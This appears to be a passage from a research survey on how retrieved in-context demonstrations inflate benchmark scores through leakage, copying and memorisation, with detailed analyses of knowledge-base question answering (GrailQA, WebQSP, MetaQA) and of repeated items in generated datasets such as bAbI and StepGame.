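In classification, the model scored 10 to 50 points higher with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones, but it struggled to beat a vote among the retrieved examples' labels. On one sentiment task, adding more demonstrations lowered the scores of both the model and the vote. Both also did worse when the researchers balanced the labels in the prompt, so the model seems to have relied on which labels were common among the retrieved examples. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues called in-context learning useless for classification with retrieved examples, since the vote gives the same accuracy without the model.

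Even so, some of the gain may be legitimate. A classifier that labels a photograph of a fox by copying the labels of the most similar training photographs is working as intended, provided that those photographs show other foxes. In a task with two labels, about half the pool shares the test item's label, so a shared label alone is not evidence of leakage. The vote measures how much of the score comes from the retrieved labels, but a separate check for duplicates is needed to tell whether those labels came from leaked items.

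In captioning and visual question answering (answering questions about an image), voting scored below the model given random demonstrations. Two images seldom need exactly the same caption, and people can ask different questions about similar images, so the most common retrieved answer is often wrong.

The model could still use answers that were close to the right one. In a further test, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues chose demonstrations by how similar their answers were to the correct answer, which would be unavailable in real use. Scores rose well above those with ordinary retrieval. The researchers call this a soft copy, because the model adapts the demonstrated answers instead of repeating one. The test amounts to deliberate leakage, and the model benefited from it even where voting did not work.

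With retrieved demonstrations, the output exactly repeated the last demonstration's answer in 12% of visual questions, excluding yes-or-no answers. For captions, the share was 24% with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. Exact copies were extremely rare with random demonstrations. Putting the most similar demonstration first instead of last reduced copying of the last answer but did not remove the preference for recent answers.

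A prediction may match the last demonstration's label because that label is correct, so a match alone does not prove copying. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) therefore measures the share of predictions that match the last label and adds two controls, one that shuffles the labels among the demonstrations and one that replaces them with arbitrary words.

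In these image tasks, most of the useful information was in the retrieved text. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, retrieved demonstrations by image similarity and then deleted their images, leaving only the questions and answers or the captions. Scores hardly changed. The images had helped to find relevant text, which the model then used. Part of the reason is that each piece of text in these models has direct access only to the image just before it, so the test question could draw on the earlier images only through the text that accompanied them.

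### Answers that need editing

How a close match helps depends on the task. A model can copy a sentiment label or a person's name unchanged, but copying other kinds of answers whole can produce a mistake. A database query may need one value changed, and a mathematics problem with new numbers needs a new calculation. The model usually has to compose a caption or a long explanation, although it may reuse phrases from the demonstrations.

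Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying the nearest demonstration always gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". The demonstrations include zud-or-um, meaning one big zud, and the prompt asks for the word for many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the nearest demonstration gives wug-or-um. The endings change in every prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

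Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to the copied and correct answers. Six gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result. The older Pythia-12B copied the answer, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B combined the definitions correctly.

They then blocked each model's access to one part of the prompt at a time. In the Pythia models that copied, hiding the ending of the nearest example had about twice the effect of hiding the word "many" in the question. In the models that combined the definitions, hiding "many" had several times the effect of hiding the ending.

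The ability to combine definitions appears late in training. In intermediate versions of OLMo-2-7B, the question began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did after 336 to 630 billion tokens. The model did better than chance at choosing the right form from four options only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. In a smaller model, suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying did not make this ability appear earlier. It weakened the copied answer but did not enable the model to produce the right one.

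A model that can combine parts of a prompt is less likely to be misled by a close example with a different answer. It should also be better at adapting a leaked solution that needs a small change. Stronger models may therefore gain less from blind copying and more from editing close matches, though Yang and colleagues did not test this on a benchmark with leaked items.

Training also affects how much a model uses a close match, so two models can get different gains from the same leaky pool. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with demonstrations in the prompt, for translation and for turning questions into formal queries. In one test condition, they deliberately leaked the answer by placing a paraphrase of the test item, with its correct answer, among random examples. Models fine-tuned with random demonstrations scored nearly the same however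 similar the examples were. Models fine-tuned with similar demonstrations scored higher as similarity rose, but most were weaker on inputs without close neighbours. These models also copied slightly more from the examples, whether or not they were relevant.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that even leading models make more copying errors as the text gets longer or more repetitive. A model might copy by finding its last few words in the original and continuing from there, which can go wrong if those words appear in several places. Copying errors should make little difference when the answer is a name or a label, but they could reduce the benefit of a leaked program or a long derivation, which tend to belong to the harder levels.

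### Demonstrations that bring out memorised text

Demonstrations can also help a model recall answers that are not in the prompt. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, using GPT-4 and four classification datasets that it had probably seen in training. They split each dataset item into two parts, gave GPT-4 the first part and asked it to write the second. The demonstrations were other items from the same dataset, split in the same way. They counted an item as memorised if the completion matched the original exactly or nearly so. GPT-4 judged the matches, and people checked its judgements.

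When the prompt included no demonstrations and didn't name the dataset, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items. It reproduced 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. Removing the labels from the demonstrations made little difference on most datasets, so the text itself seems to have prompted the recall.

Golchin and colleagues then measured GPT-4's accuracy on the ordinary classification tasks with the same numbers of demonstrations. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and the share of items reproduced:

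| Dataset | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.00 |
| TREC | What kind of answer does a question need? | 0.91 |
| DBpedia | What is an encyclopedia entry about? | 0.88 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.30 |

Accuracy was higher with demonstrations than without them on the first three datasets, where GPT-4 reproduced roughly 40% of items or more. On RTE, it never reproduced more than 24% of items, and demonstrations did not help. Accuracy was also higher on memorised items than on the rest in nearly all conditions. Golchin and colleagues took this as a sign that memorisation contributes to the success of few-shot prompting.

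The evidence for that is fairly weak. Each correlation rests on five points, one for each number of demonstrations, and any two quantities that rise as demonstrations are added will correlate strongly. The 40% threshold comes from only four datasets. Higher accuracy on memorised items could also mean those items are easier.

Some of the apparent recall may be ordinary inference. One WNLI item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and its second part is "Pete is very successful". A model can learn from the demonstrations that the second part replaces the pronoun with a name, and can tell from the label which name to use, so it could write the sentence without ever having seen it. When Golchin and colleagues removed the labels, the WNLI score at 200 demonstrations fell by 22.5 points. They traced the fall to first sentences that have two possible second parts, but the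 same pattern would also be expected if GPT-4 had been inferring the answers. The TREC and DBpedia results don't have this particular problem, although some question endings are easy to guess.

If demonstrations bring out memorised answers, random ones do so too, so much of the effect would cancel out of the retrieval gain, but not out of a comparison between few-shot and zero-shot prompting. Similar demonstrations might bring out more memorised text than random ones, but this experiment did not compare the two.

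### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of either identical-input test on a reasoning model or a leading model of 2025 or 2026, or of the GPT-4 memorisation study on a newer model. The copying rates of 74% to 94% come from two very old models, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would follow a planted answer.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) provides the closest evidence for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It reports that when a demonstration and a question share much of their wording, these models often treat them as the same problem and copy intermediate steps, and sometimes the conclusion. The paper describes errors on problems that differ, so it doesn't give a copying rate for true duplicates. A reasoning model could also work through the problem and reject a wrong label, which GPT-J had no opportunity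 to do.

Current models reuse a lot of the prompt's text. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-word sequences in seven models' reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20% for Claude to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8% as the prompts grew to 64,000 tokens. Much of this may be the models harmlessly restating the problem, and the study did not test whether they took their final answers from solved examples.

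## Knowledge-base questions: a 20-point gain on familiar items and almost none elsewhere

A knowledge base stores facts as links between named things, or entities, such as a film and its director. Freebase, which most benchmarks for this task use, holds about 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. A system usually answers a question by translating it into a formal query, called a logical form, and running that query on the knowledge base. The model writes the query, not the answer, but it can copy a query from a demonstration and may need to change only one name.

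Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot In-context Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, give the example "data compression is the genre of which file format?" Its logical form is:

`(AND computer.file_format (JOIN computer.file_format.genre m.0279m))`

`m.0279m` is Freebase's identifier for data compression. JOIN collects everything linked to data compression by the genre relation, and AND keeps only the file formats. A training question about file formats in another genre would have the same query except for the identifier.

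The model also has to name the relations, which are hard to guess. For instance, it might write `medicine.manufactured_drug.shape` when the relation in Freebase is `medicine.manufactured_drug_form.shape`. If a demonstration uses the right relation, the model doesn't have to guess its name.

### GrailQA's three levels

*Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) introduced GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions over Freebase with three difficulty levels. A question's level depends on the relations, classes and functions (such as counting) in its logical form, but not on the entities. Let S_q be the set of relations, classes and functions for question q, and S_train the set of all those in the training split.

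- **i.i.d.** (independent and identically distributed): every item in S_q is in S_train, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions.
- **Compositional**: every item in S_q is in S_train, but no training question has the same logical form.
- **Zero-shot**: at least one item in S_q is missing from S_train. The name has nothing to do with prompting without demonstrations.

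Suppose the training split has questions about who produced a show, where a show was staged, and how many people a theatre holds. A question about large theatres that staged a certain producer's shows is then compositional. A question about who created a television programme is much simpler, but it is zero-shot if no training question uses that relation. The levels therefore measure how new a question is relative to the training split. About 69% of GrailQA's questions involve a single relation.

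Gu and colleagues built the dataset in a way that almost guarantees close matches at the i.i.d. level. A program generated 4,969 basic logical forms, and graduate students wrote a question for each. Crowd workers reworded each question about five times, and the program substituted other entities into the forms. Each final question combines a wording with an entity, so each basic form has about 13 questions on average.

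Half of the test questions are zero-shot and come from subject areas that the training split lacks. A quarter are compositional. Gu and colleagues drew the remaining quarter, the i.i.d. questions, at random from the same pool as the training split, and about nine-tenths of that pool went to training. An average i.i.d. test question should therefore have around 11 siblings (questions with the same basic form) in the training split. Changing the entity in a sibling's query makes it correct for the test question, and sometimes even the entity is the same. Compositional and zero-shot questions have no siblings in training by definition.

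### Forty random demonstrations or forty similar ones

Li and colleagues' system, KB-BINDER, works in two stages. It first prompts Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with 40 training questions and their logical forms to draft a logical form for the test question. A program then replaces the names in the draft with the closest ones in Freebase and runs the resulting queries. The system does this for six drafts and returns the most common answer.

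In one version the 40 demonstrations are random. In the other, BM25 picks the 40 training questions most similar to the test question, out of 44,337. Li and colleagues expected this to help most with i.i.d. questions, because the retrieved logical forms might contain relations that are related or "even exactly the same". The table gives F1 scores, which allow partial credit for an incomplete list of answers, and multiplies each gain by the level's share of the test set:

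| Level | Share | Random | Retrieved | Gain | Contribution to overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 25% | 57.4 | 77.4 | +20.0 | +5.0 |
| Compositional | 25% | 56.6 | 58.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Zero-shot | 50% | 55.1 | 49.9 | −5.2 | −2.6 |
| Reported overall | | 56.0 | 58.5 | +2.5 | |

Codex's scores on the three levels differ by at most 2.3 points with random demonstrations, but by up to 27.5 points with retrieved ones. So retrieval created the gap, because the i.i.d. questions were hardly any easier for Codex without it.

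This makes sense because a random prompt rarely contains a sibling of the test question. An i.i.d. test question has about 11 siblings among the 44,337 training questions, so the chance that 40 random demonstrations include one is roughly 1%. Nearly every question is therefore new relative to the prompt. Li and colleagues explained the even scores in much the same way.

Systems trained on the whole training split show a similar gap. TIARA, one of the best at the time, scored 90.6 on i.i.d. questions, 76.5 on compositional ones and 73.9 on zero-shot ones. A weaker system that Gu and colleagues trained without a pre-trained language model scored 51.6, 18.5 and 3.1. Retrieval gives a prompted model access to the same training questions, and its scores by level start to resemble those of a trained system.

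The contributions in the table add up to 2.8 points, slightly more than the reported 2.5. An i.i.d. share of just under 24% would account for the difference. The overall gain is small only because the loss on zero-shot questions largely offsets the 5 points from the i.i.d. level. If the three levels had equal shares, the same results would give an overall gain of 5.5 points.

The formula introduced earlier gives a rough estimate of inflation from these figures. Nearly every i.i.d. question has a close match, so the formula requires a guess at how much retrieval would help on those questions without one. The nearest available figure is the compositional gain of 1.7 points. Inflation is then 0.25 × (20.0 − 1.7), or about 4.6 points, which is more than the whole overall gain. Inflation can therefore be large even when the overall gain is small. This estimate counts any reuse of a sibling's query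 as inflation, which is open to dispute.

Li and colleagues' error analysis suggests that siblings help because they contain the right structure and the right relations, the two parts the system most often got wrong without retrieval. On 500 development questions, a version with a single draft and no retrieval produced the right structure 66% of the time, the right relations 78% and the right entities 90%. Multiplying the three gives 46%, close to the 47% of test queries that this version got exactly right.

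The loss on zero-shot questions is less certain than the i.i.d. gain, because scores with random demonstrations vary by several points depending on which examples are drawn. That variation could account for part of the 5-point drop, but it is too small to explain the 20-point rise. The drop may also occur because similar-looking questions from the wrong subject area lead the model to use the wrong relations, while random ones show more variety.

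### WebQSP and GraphQA

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison, with 100 demonstrations, on two datasets that each have only one kind of test question. The questions are all i.i.d. in WebQSP, the set of simple questions used to build ComplexWebQuestions, and all compositional in GraphQA (also called GraphQ or GraphQuestions).

| Dataset | Level | Training questions | Random | Retrieved | Gain |
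|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | i.i.d. | 3,098 | 53.2 | 74.4 | +21.2 |
| GraphQA | Compositional | 2,381 | 39.5 | 38.7 | −0.8 |

Li and colleagues attributed the difference to question type. WebQSP's test questions resemble the retrieved demonstrations more closely, while GraphQA's are all new combinations. The gains on the two datasets are close to those on the matching GrailQA levels (20.0 and 1.7 points).

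The two pools are similar in size, and GraphQA is the more repetitive dataset. According to Gu and colleagues, its 5,166 questions share just 500 basic logical forms, or about ten questions per form. WebQSP has about six. But GraphQA's builders split it by logical form, so retrieval cannot find a training question with the same form as a test question. Talmor and Berant fixed ComplexWebQuestions in much the same way, by splitting it by seed question.

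Some of WebQSP's gain may come from repeated questions rather than merely similar ones. If the share of repeats is the same as in WebQuestions, its parent dataset (27.5%), and retrieval took all of those questions from 53.2 to a perfect score, they would add about 13 points. That leaves at least 8 of the 21 points to explain, so questions with the same form but another entity probably matter too. (If repeated questions scored below average without retrieval, their contribution could be larger.)

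### Enlarging the pool

Comparing random with retrieved demonstrations changes both how similar they are and how varied. An experiment in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (2022) separates out the effect of pool size. Codex always received ten demonstrations, which BM25 chose from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000 random training questions. With a pool of ten, the prompt simply contains the whole pool. The system, called Pangu, also works differently from KB-BINDER. A program builds valid queries step by step from the knowledge base, and the model only scores them, so it never has to guess the name of a relation. The F1 scores were:

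| Questions | Pool of 10 | Pool of 100 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA, i.i.d. | 58.1 | 62.9 | 73.7 |
| GrailQA, compositional | 51.2 | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| GrailQA, zero-shot | 57.8 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| WebQSP | 45.9 | 54.5 | 68.3 |
| GraphQA | 42.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 |

The first increase, from 10 to 100 examples, improved results on all three GrailQA levels, most of all on compositional questions. Since compositional questions have no siblings, their gain looks like legitimate learning from related examples. The second increase added nearly 11 points on i.i.d. questions and 14 on WebQSP, but almost nothing elsewhere. *Don't Generate, Discriminate* describes the WebQSP gain as expected for an i.i.d. dataset.

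Siblings may not account for all of the second rise, and questions that share a relation but not the whole logical form probably helped too. If GrailQA's questions are spread evenly over their logical forms, about a fifth of the i.i.d. test questions would have a sibling in a random pool of 1,000. Even perfect scores on those would add only about 8 points. However, the spread may well be uneven, and the system was tested with only one pool of each size on the full test set.

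The paper labels these results 10-shot, 100-shot and 1000-shot according to the size of the pool that examples are drawn from, but each prompt contains ten examples. Li and colleagues call their retrieved version 40-shot, although it searches all 44,337 training questions.

### The same comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo

OpenAI later withdrew Codex. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Code-Style In-Context Learning for Knowledge-Based Question Answering*, reran KB-BINDER with gpt-3.5-turbo and compared it with their own system, KB-Coder. KB-Coder has the model write a series of Python function calls in place of a logical form, because models have seen far more Python. It also adds the name of one Freebase relation that resembles the test question. For retrieval, both systems used a sentence encoder. The results are F1 scores on GrailQA's development set, averaged over three runs, first with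 random and then with retrieved demonstrations:

| System | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BINDER, one draft | 43.3 → 79.7 | 36.6 → 48.5 | 44.0 → 40.8 | 42.2 → 51.7 |
| KB-Coder, one draft | 45.5 → 80.2 | 38.6 → 54.8 | 47.3 → 50.6 | 44.9 → 58.5 |
| KB-BINDER, six drafts | 48.3 → 80.9 | 48.8 → 53.6 | 41.8 → 50.7 | 50.8 → 58.5 |
| KB-Coder, six drafts | 49.3 → 81.0 | 49.6 → 57.8 | 43.2 → 54.1 | 51.7 → 61.3 |

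The i.i.d. gain is 32 to 36 points, even larger than with Codex. All four versions score about 80, regardless of the system or the number of drafts. This suggests that once siblings are in the prompt, the rest of the design makes little difference on familiar questions. On compositional and zero-shot questions, KB-Coder still clearly outperforms KB-BINDER.

Compositional questions gained 5 to 16 points, much more than the 1.7 that Li and colleagues measured. All the relations in these questions occur somewhere in the training split, so retrieval can supply the right names even when no training question has the right combination. Better formatting is not the main reason, because KB-Coder's compositional score rose by 16 points while the share of its single drafts with invalid syntax barely changed, from 3.0% with random demonstrations to 3.1% with retrieved ones.

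The zero-shot scores rose in three of the four comparisons, which seems to contradict the earlier result, but two of those increases are doubtful. With six drafts and random demonstrations, each system's published overall score is higher than its score on any of the three levels, which is impossible for a weighted average. If the overall scores and the other two levels are right, the zero-shot scores before retrieval should be about 53 and 54. KB-BINDER would then have lost about 2 points and KB-Coder gained almost nothing. The overall scores for single drafts and for retrieved demonstrations match the weighted averages of their levels, apart from small differences.

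The remaining gain is KB-Coder's rise from 47.3 to 50.6 with one draft. Its score with random demonstrations had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the three runs, so the rise could easily be chance. KB-BINDER's loss of 3.2 points is no more reliable. The safest conclusion from these and the Codex results is that retrieving training questions does little for questions about relations the training split lacks. The extra relation from Freebase did help with those questions. When Nie and colleagues removed it, zero-shot scores fell sharply and scores at the other levels hardly changed.

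They also tested both systems on the other two datasets. WebQSP scores rose by 14 to 17 points in all four comparisons, while GraphQA scores changed by −2.0 to +0.8 points. This is the same contrast as with Codex, although the model and retriever were different.

Nie and colleagues describe only the versions with fixed demonstrations as strictly few-shot. They say they used the retrieval versions to explore an upper bound on performance when the whole training set is available.

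### MetaQA: where the longest questions gained

MetaQA grades its questions by complexity. Its questions are about films, and each requires following one, two or three links in a small knowledge base, known as hops. Li and colleagues gave Codex five demonstrations and used one draft. The percentages of questions for which the system's top answer was right were:

| Hops | Random | Retrieved | Gain |
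|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 92.9 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 96.4 | 99.5 | +3.1 |

If simple questions always gained most from retrieval, the order would be the reverse. The likely reason is that MetaQA's questions come from templates. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph*, designed 21 types of two-hop question and 15 types of three-hop question, with ten templates for each type. *UniKGQA* (2022) counts the templates and the training questions that use them:

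| Hops | Templates | Training questions per template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 597 |
| 2 | 210 | 567 |
| 3 | 150 | 761 |

With hundreds of training questions per template, retrieval should find a close match for nearly any test question. Three-hop questions are more complex than one-hop questions but no more novel, and they have slightly more training questions per template. Without retrieval, five randomly chosen three-hop examples cover at most a third of the 15 question types, so Codex had to work out most queries from examples of other types.

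Madani, Joseph and Srihari (2023), in *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming*, found further evidence that the three-hop questions are the most uniform. They trained a small model to translate MetaQA questions into queries. With only 250 training examples, their best run answered 100% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 98.67% of one-hop and 97.77% of two-hop questions. They concluded that three-hop questions are the easiest to learn because their wording varies least.

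Templates explain why three-hop questions could benefit, but not why one-hop questions, which had more room to improve, didn't. Perhaps the one-hop errors came from a step that demonstrations can't help with, such as choosing between two films with the same title. The best trained systems of the time also did slightly worse on one-hop questions (97.7%) than on longer ones (100%). Madani and colleagues eventually reached 100% on all three levels with 1,000 examples, using a method that fills in the correct entity's identifier separately. Their result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. All the differences are small because Codex did so well with random demonstrations.

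Zhang, Dai and colleagues observed that a simple model could answer many MetaQA test questions by remembering which entities went together in training. In a version with few labelled entities, it scored 18.1% on one-hop questions, 23.2% on two-hop and 25.3% on three-hop. This further kind of overlap did not affect KB-BINDER, whose demonstrations contain queries and no answers. A few-shot method that put answers in the prompt might benefit from it, and again the longest questions might gain most.

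### Wrong answers in the datasets

Researchers still use these datasets. *GAPD* (2026) evaluates a system on GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQA, and reports GrailQA scores by level. Its table of prompting methods lists KB-BINDER and KB-Coder with one draft and random demonstrations. KB-Coder's i.i.d. score there is 45.5, but the same system scored 80.2 with retrieved demonstrations. By Perez and colleagues' standard, the score with retrieval should be compared with those of systems trained on the full training split.

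Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples of answers from 16 such datasets by hand. They did not look for overlap between training and test questions, but they found many wrong, outdated or incomplete answers:

| Dataset | Questions checked | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GraphQA | 60 | 70% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% |
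| MetaQA | 60 | 20% |

The samples are small, so the GrailQA figure could be off by about 12 points either way. The figure also seems hard to reconcile with the 5.6% error rate that Gu and colleagues found in their own check, but they checked whether each question matched its query, whereas the later audit checked whether the answer was true. A system that runs the right query on the same old copy of Freebase gets the same outdated answer as the benchmark and is marked correct. Systems can therefore score 99.5% on a dataset in which most of the answers may be wrong.

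Mismatches between questions and their queries could inflate the retrieval gain. Of 100 basic GrailQA questions that Gu and colleagues checked, three did not match their logical forms, usually because someone had misread the direction of a relation. Every question derived from the same form inherits the mistake. A model that copies the query from one of these questions would then be marked right on another, while a model that understood the question correctly would be marked wrong. At a rate of about 3%, such errors could explain only a small part of a 20-point gain in GrailQA. The error rate may be higher in WebQSP, which, for example, lists 2005 as the answer to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

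### Is the i.i.d. gain leakage?

There is a good case that reusing a sibling's query is legitimate, since people often ask the same kind of question about different things. *Case-based Reasoning for Natural Language Queries over Knowledge Bases* (2021) presents a method that retrieves similar training questions and learns to reuse parts of their logical forms. GrailQA's i.i.d. level is designed to test whether a system can handle familiar kinds of questions. Unless the entity is also the same, the prompt doesn't contain the test answer, so the system still has to identify the right entity and look up the fact.

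On the other hand, the model's task is to write the query, and a sibling contains a query that is correct after one substitution, so it is prompt leakage under the definition used for other tasks. A program could do the same without a language model by taking the query of the most similar training question and replacing the entity. The number of siblings in GrailQA also reflects how its builders generated the questions, and a real user's next question may not have 11 siblings among past queries.

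The disagreement is partly about what a score should measure. The retrieved score of 77.4 is a reasonable estimate of how KB-BINDER would do on more questions from the same collection, but a poor estimate of how well Codex can translate an unfamiliar question into a query. The compositional score of 58.3 is a better guide to that. Both scores are correct, but an average over the levels doesn't measure either kind of performance.

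It would be possible to measure how much of the gain depends on siblings, though neither Li and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues report doing so. The test is to take the i.i.d. questions, remove material from the pool in stages, and rerun the system each time:

1. Remove training questions with the same logical form and the same entity. Any drop in the score comes from rewordings of the test question itself, which is leakage on any definition.
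2. Remove the remaining training questions with the same basic logical form. Any further drop comes from queries that needed only a new entity.
3. Keep everything else, including questions that share a relation. Whatever gain remains over random demonstrations is learning from related examples.

The size of the first group in GrailQA is unclear. When Gu and colleagues sampled the final questions, they greatly reduced the chance of choosing the same wording again but only halved the chance of reusing the same query. Some queries probably appear several times in different words, and probably on both sides of the i.i.d. split, since it is random.

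If the second step cut the i.i.d. gain to a few points, nearly all of the original gain would depend on having a sibling. The compositional results suggest a large drop, but they come from different questions, so they can't replace the test. Running the program that swaps the entity into the nearest query would also help. If it scored close to 77 on i.i.d. questions, the model would be adding little.

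*Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (Jiang and Usbeck, 2022) describes an algorithm that could do the filtering. It lists the relations, classes and functions in each query and compares them with those in the training queries. A question is i.i.d. if the same combination occurs in training, compositional if only the combination is new, and zero-shot if any item is new. Because the algorithm ignores how the items are arranged, it may treat two different queries as the same, so a filter based on it would remove slightly too much. The paper also reports that GrailQA does not fully match its own definitions, so some questions may be at the wrong level.

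Jiang and Usbeck used the algorithm to re-split other datasets so that the test split had more unfamiliar questions. One was LC-QuAD, whose questions were generated from templates. In the original test split, 43.4% of questions were i.i.d., 55.9% compositional and 0.7% zero-shot. TeBaQA, a system that matches questions to query templates, scored an F1 of 0.0 at every level of the new split. They concluded that features of the test questions had leaked into the original training split through the shared templates. TeBaQA learns from the training split without prompting. A language model would presumably not fall to zero, since Codex scored above 50 on GrailQA's unfamiliar questions with 40 random demonstrations.

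## Synthetic reasoning and a small reading corpus: why short items repeat across splits

GrailQA's familiar questions share logical forms with training questions because its builders derived about 13 questions from each form. When a program generates a whole dataset, short items can repeat even if nobody deliberately reuses any, because the program can produce only a limited number of different ones. We can estimate how many repeats to expect by counting the possible items.

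### Expected overlap

If each item has k steps and the program picks each step from N options, it can produce M = N^k different items. Every extra step multiplies M by N, but dataset builders usually generate about the same number of items at each length.

Let the training split contain n items, each drawn at random from the M possible ones. One draw misses a given test item with probability 1 − 1/M, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^n. The expected share of test items that also appear in training is therefore

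share seen = 1 − (1 − 1/M)^n ≈ 1 − exp(−n/M)

With 100 options per step and 10,000 training items, this gives:

| Steps | Possible items | Average copies of each in training | Test items also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^−16 | practically 0% |

Once M is much larger than n, the share is roughly n/M, so each additional step divides it by 100. A bigger training split barely raises the share for long items. With 100,000 training items, 9.5% of the three-step test items would repeat, but still practically none of the ten-step ones.

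The number of copies also matters if the model receives retrieved demonstrations, because a search for a one-step test item could fill the whole prompt with copies of it. Kossen and colleagues found that four copies had a much larger effect than one.

The formula assumes that every item is equally likely. If some items are more common than others and M is much larger than n, the overlap will be higher, because the common items tend to appear in both splits.

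### Four names and four directions in bAbI

bAbI is a set of 20 generated tasks in which a system reads a short story and answers a question about it. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, checked the two tasks that involve spatial reasoning. Task 17 asks how objects are placed relative to one another, and task 19 asks for the path from one place to another. Each has 10,000 training items and 1,000 test items.

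In task 17, 23.2% of test items also appeared in training. For task 19, the researchers compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of these pairs appeared in training. The different matching rules account for some of the gap between the two figures, since ignoring irrelevant sentences makes a match more likely.

This much overlap is unsurprising, because the stories use only four names and four directions, and each question can be answered from one or two sentences. If the formula holds, an overlap of 80.2% implies that task 19 has only about 6,200 different combinations of question and relevant sentences, fewer than the number of training items.

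The formula also predicts that a training split of 1,000 items would cut the overlap in task 19 to 15%. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, list published scores for QRN, a small network trained on each task, with both amounts of data:

| Task | Overlap with 10,000 items | QRN's accuracy | Predicted overlap with 1,000 items | QRN's accuracy |
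|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 23.2% | 95.9% | 2.6% | 65.6% |
| 19 | 80.2% | 99.9% | 15% | 21.3% |

The fall on task 19 fits a system that mostly memorised, although a smaller training split also gives a network less to learn from. Memorising exact items cannot explain the 95.9% on task 17, because a system that remembered every repeated item and guessed the yes-or-no answers to the rest would score about 62%. QRN must have learned something that also worked on new items, perhaps partly from training items that differed from them only in a detail.

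GPT-3 did much worse with a few fixed demonstrations, scoring 66.0% on task 17 and 21.0% on task 19 in tests by Yang, Ishay and Lee. They did not try retrieved demonstrations, but a lookup program that ignored irrelevant sentences could score at least 80% on task 19 by returning stored answers. Retrieval from this pool might therefore raise a model's score by dozens of points without making the model any better at finding paths. But an ordinary text search would miss some matches, because it compares whole stories and the irrelevant sentences differ.

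### Repeats in StepGame

Shi and colleagues built the StepGame dataset to avoid these problems. Each story has k sentences that link k + 1 letters in a chain, such as "X is to the left of K". The question asks where one letter lies relative to another, and there are nine possible answers. With 26 letters and eight directions, the number of possible items is

M = (k + 1)! × C(26, k + 1) × 16^k × (k!/2) × 2 × C(k + 1, 2)

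where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first two factors count the ways to choose and arrange the letters. The 16 comes from eight directions, each of which a sentence can state from either end. The next factor accounts for the order of the sentences, and the last two count the possible questions.

The formula gives 10,400 items for k = 1, about 24 million for k = 2 and about 53 billion for k = 3. With 10,000 training items at each length, the expected overlaps are 62%, 0.04% and 0.00002%.

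The measured overlap was 1.09%, and all of it came from one-step items. The paper does not specify whether this percentage covers all 100,000 test items (10,000 at each length from 1 to 10) or only those of lengths 1 to 5, which also occur in training. In the first case, 1,090 items repeat, or 10.9% of the one-step items. In the second, about 5.5% of the one-step items repeat.

Either way, the counting argument correctly predicts which level has the repeats but greatly overestimates how many. The generator may have removed some duplicates, or the comparison may have been stricter than the paper describes.

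Even at the one-step level, exact repeats could raise a few-shot score only slightly. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) found in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a version of GPT-3 with fixed demonstrations scored 77% on one-step items. If 10.9% of those items had a copy in the pool and the model always copied its answer, the model's one-step score would rise by about 2.5 points, and its average over ten lengths by a quarter of a point. GPT-4 already scored 100% on one-step items, so repeats could not raise its score there.

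### Why wording and extra sentences hide repeats

The 1.09% figure describes the stories before the program turned them into English. To write each sentence, the program picks one of about 26 templates for the direction in question. "A is directly north east of B" and "A is above B at 2 o'clock" state the same fact in different words. The expected overlap for one-step items therefore depends on what counts as the same item:

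| What has to match | Possible items | Test items expected in training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | about 270,000 | 4% |
| The statement and the question | 10,400 | 62% |
| The fact and the question, with the fact stated from either end | 5,200 | 85% |

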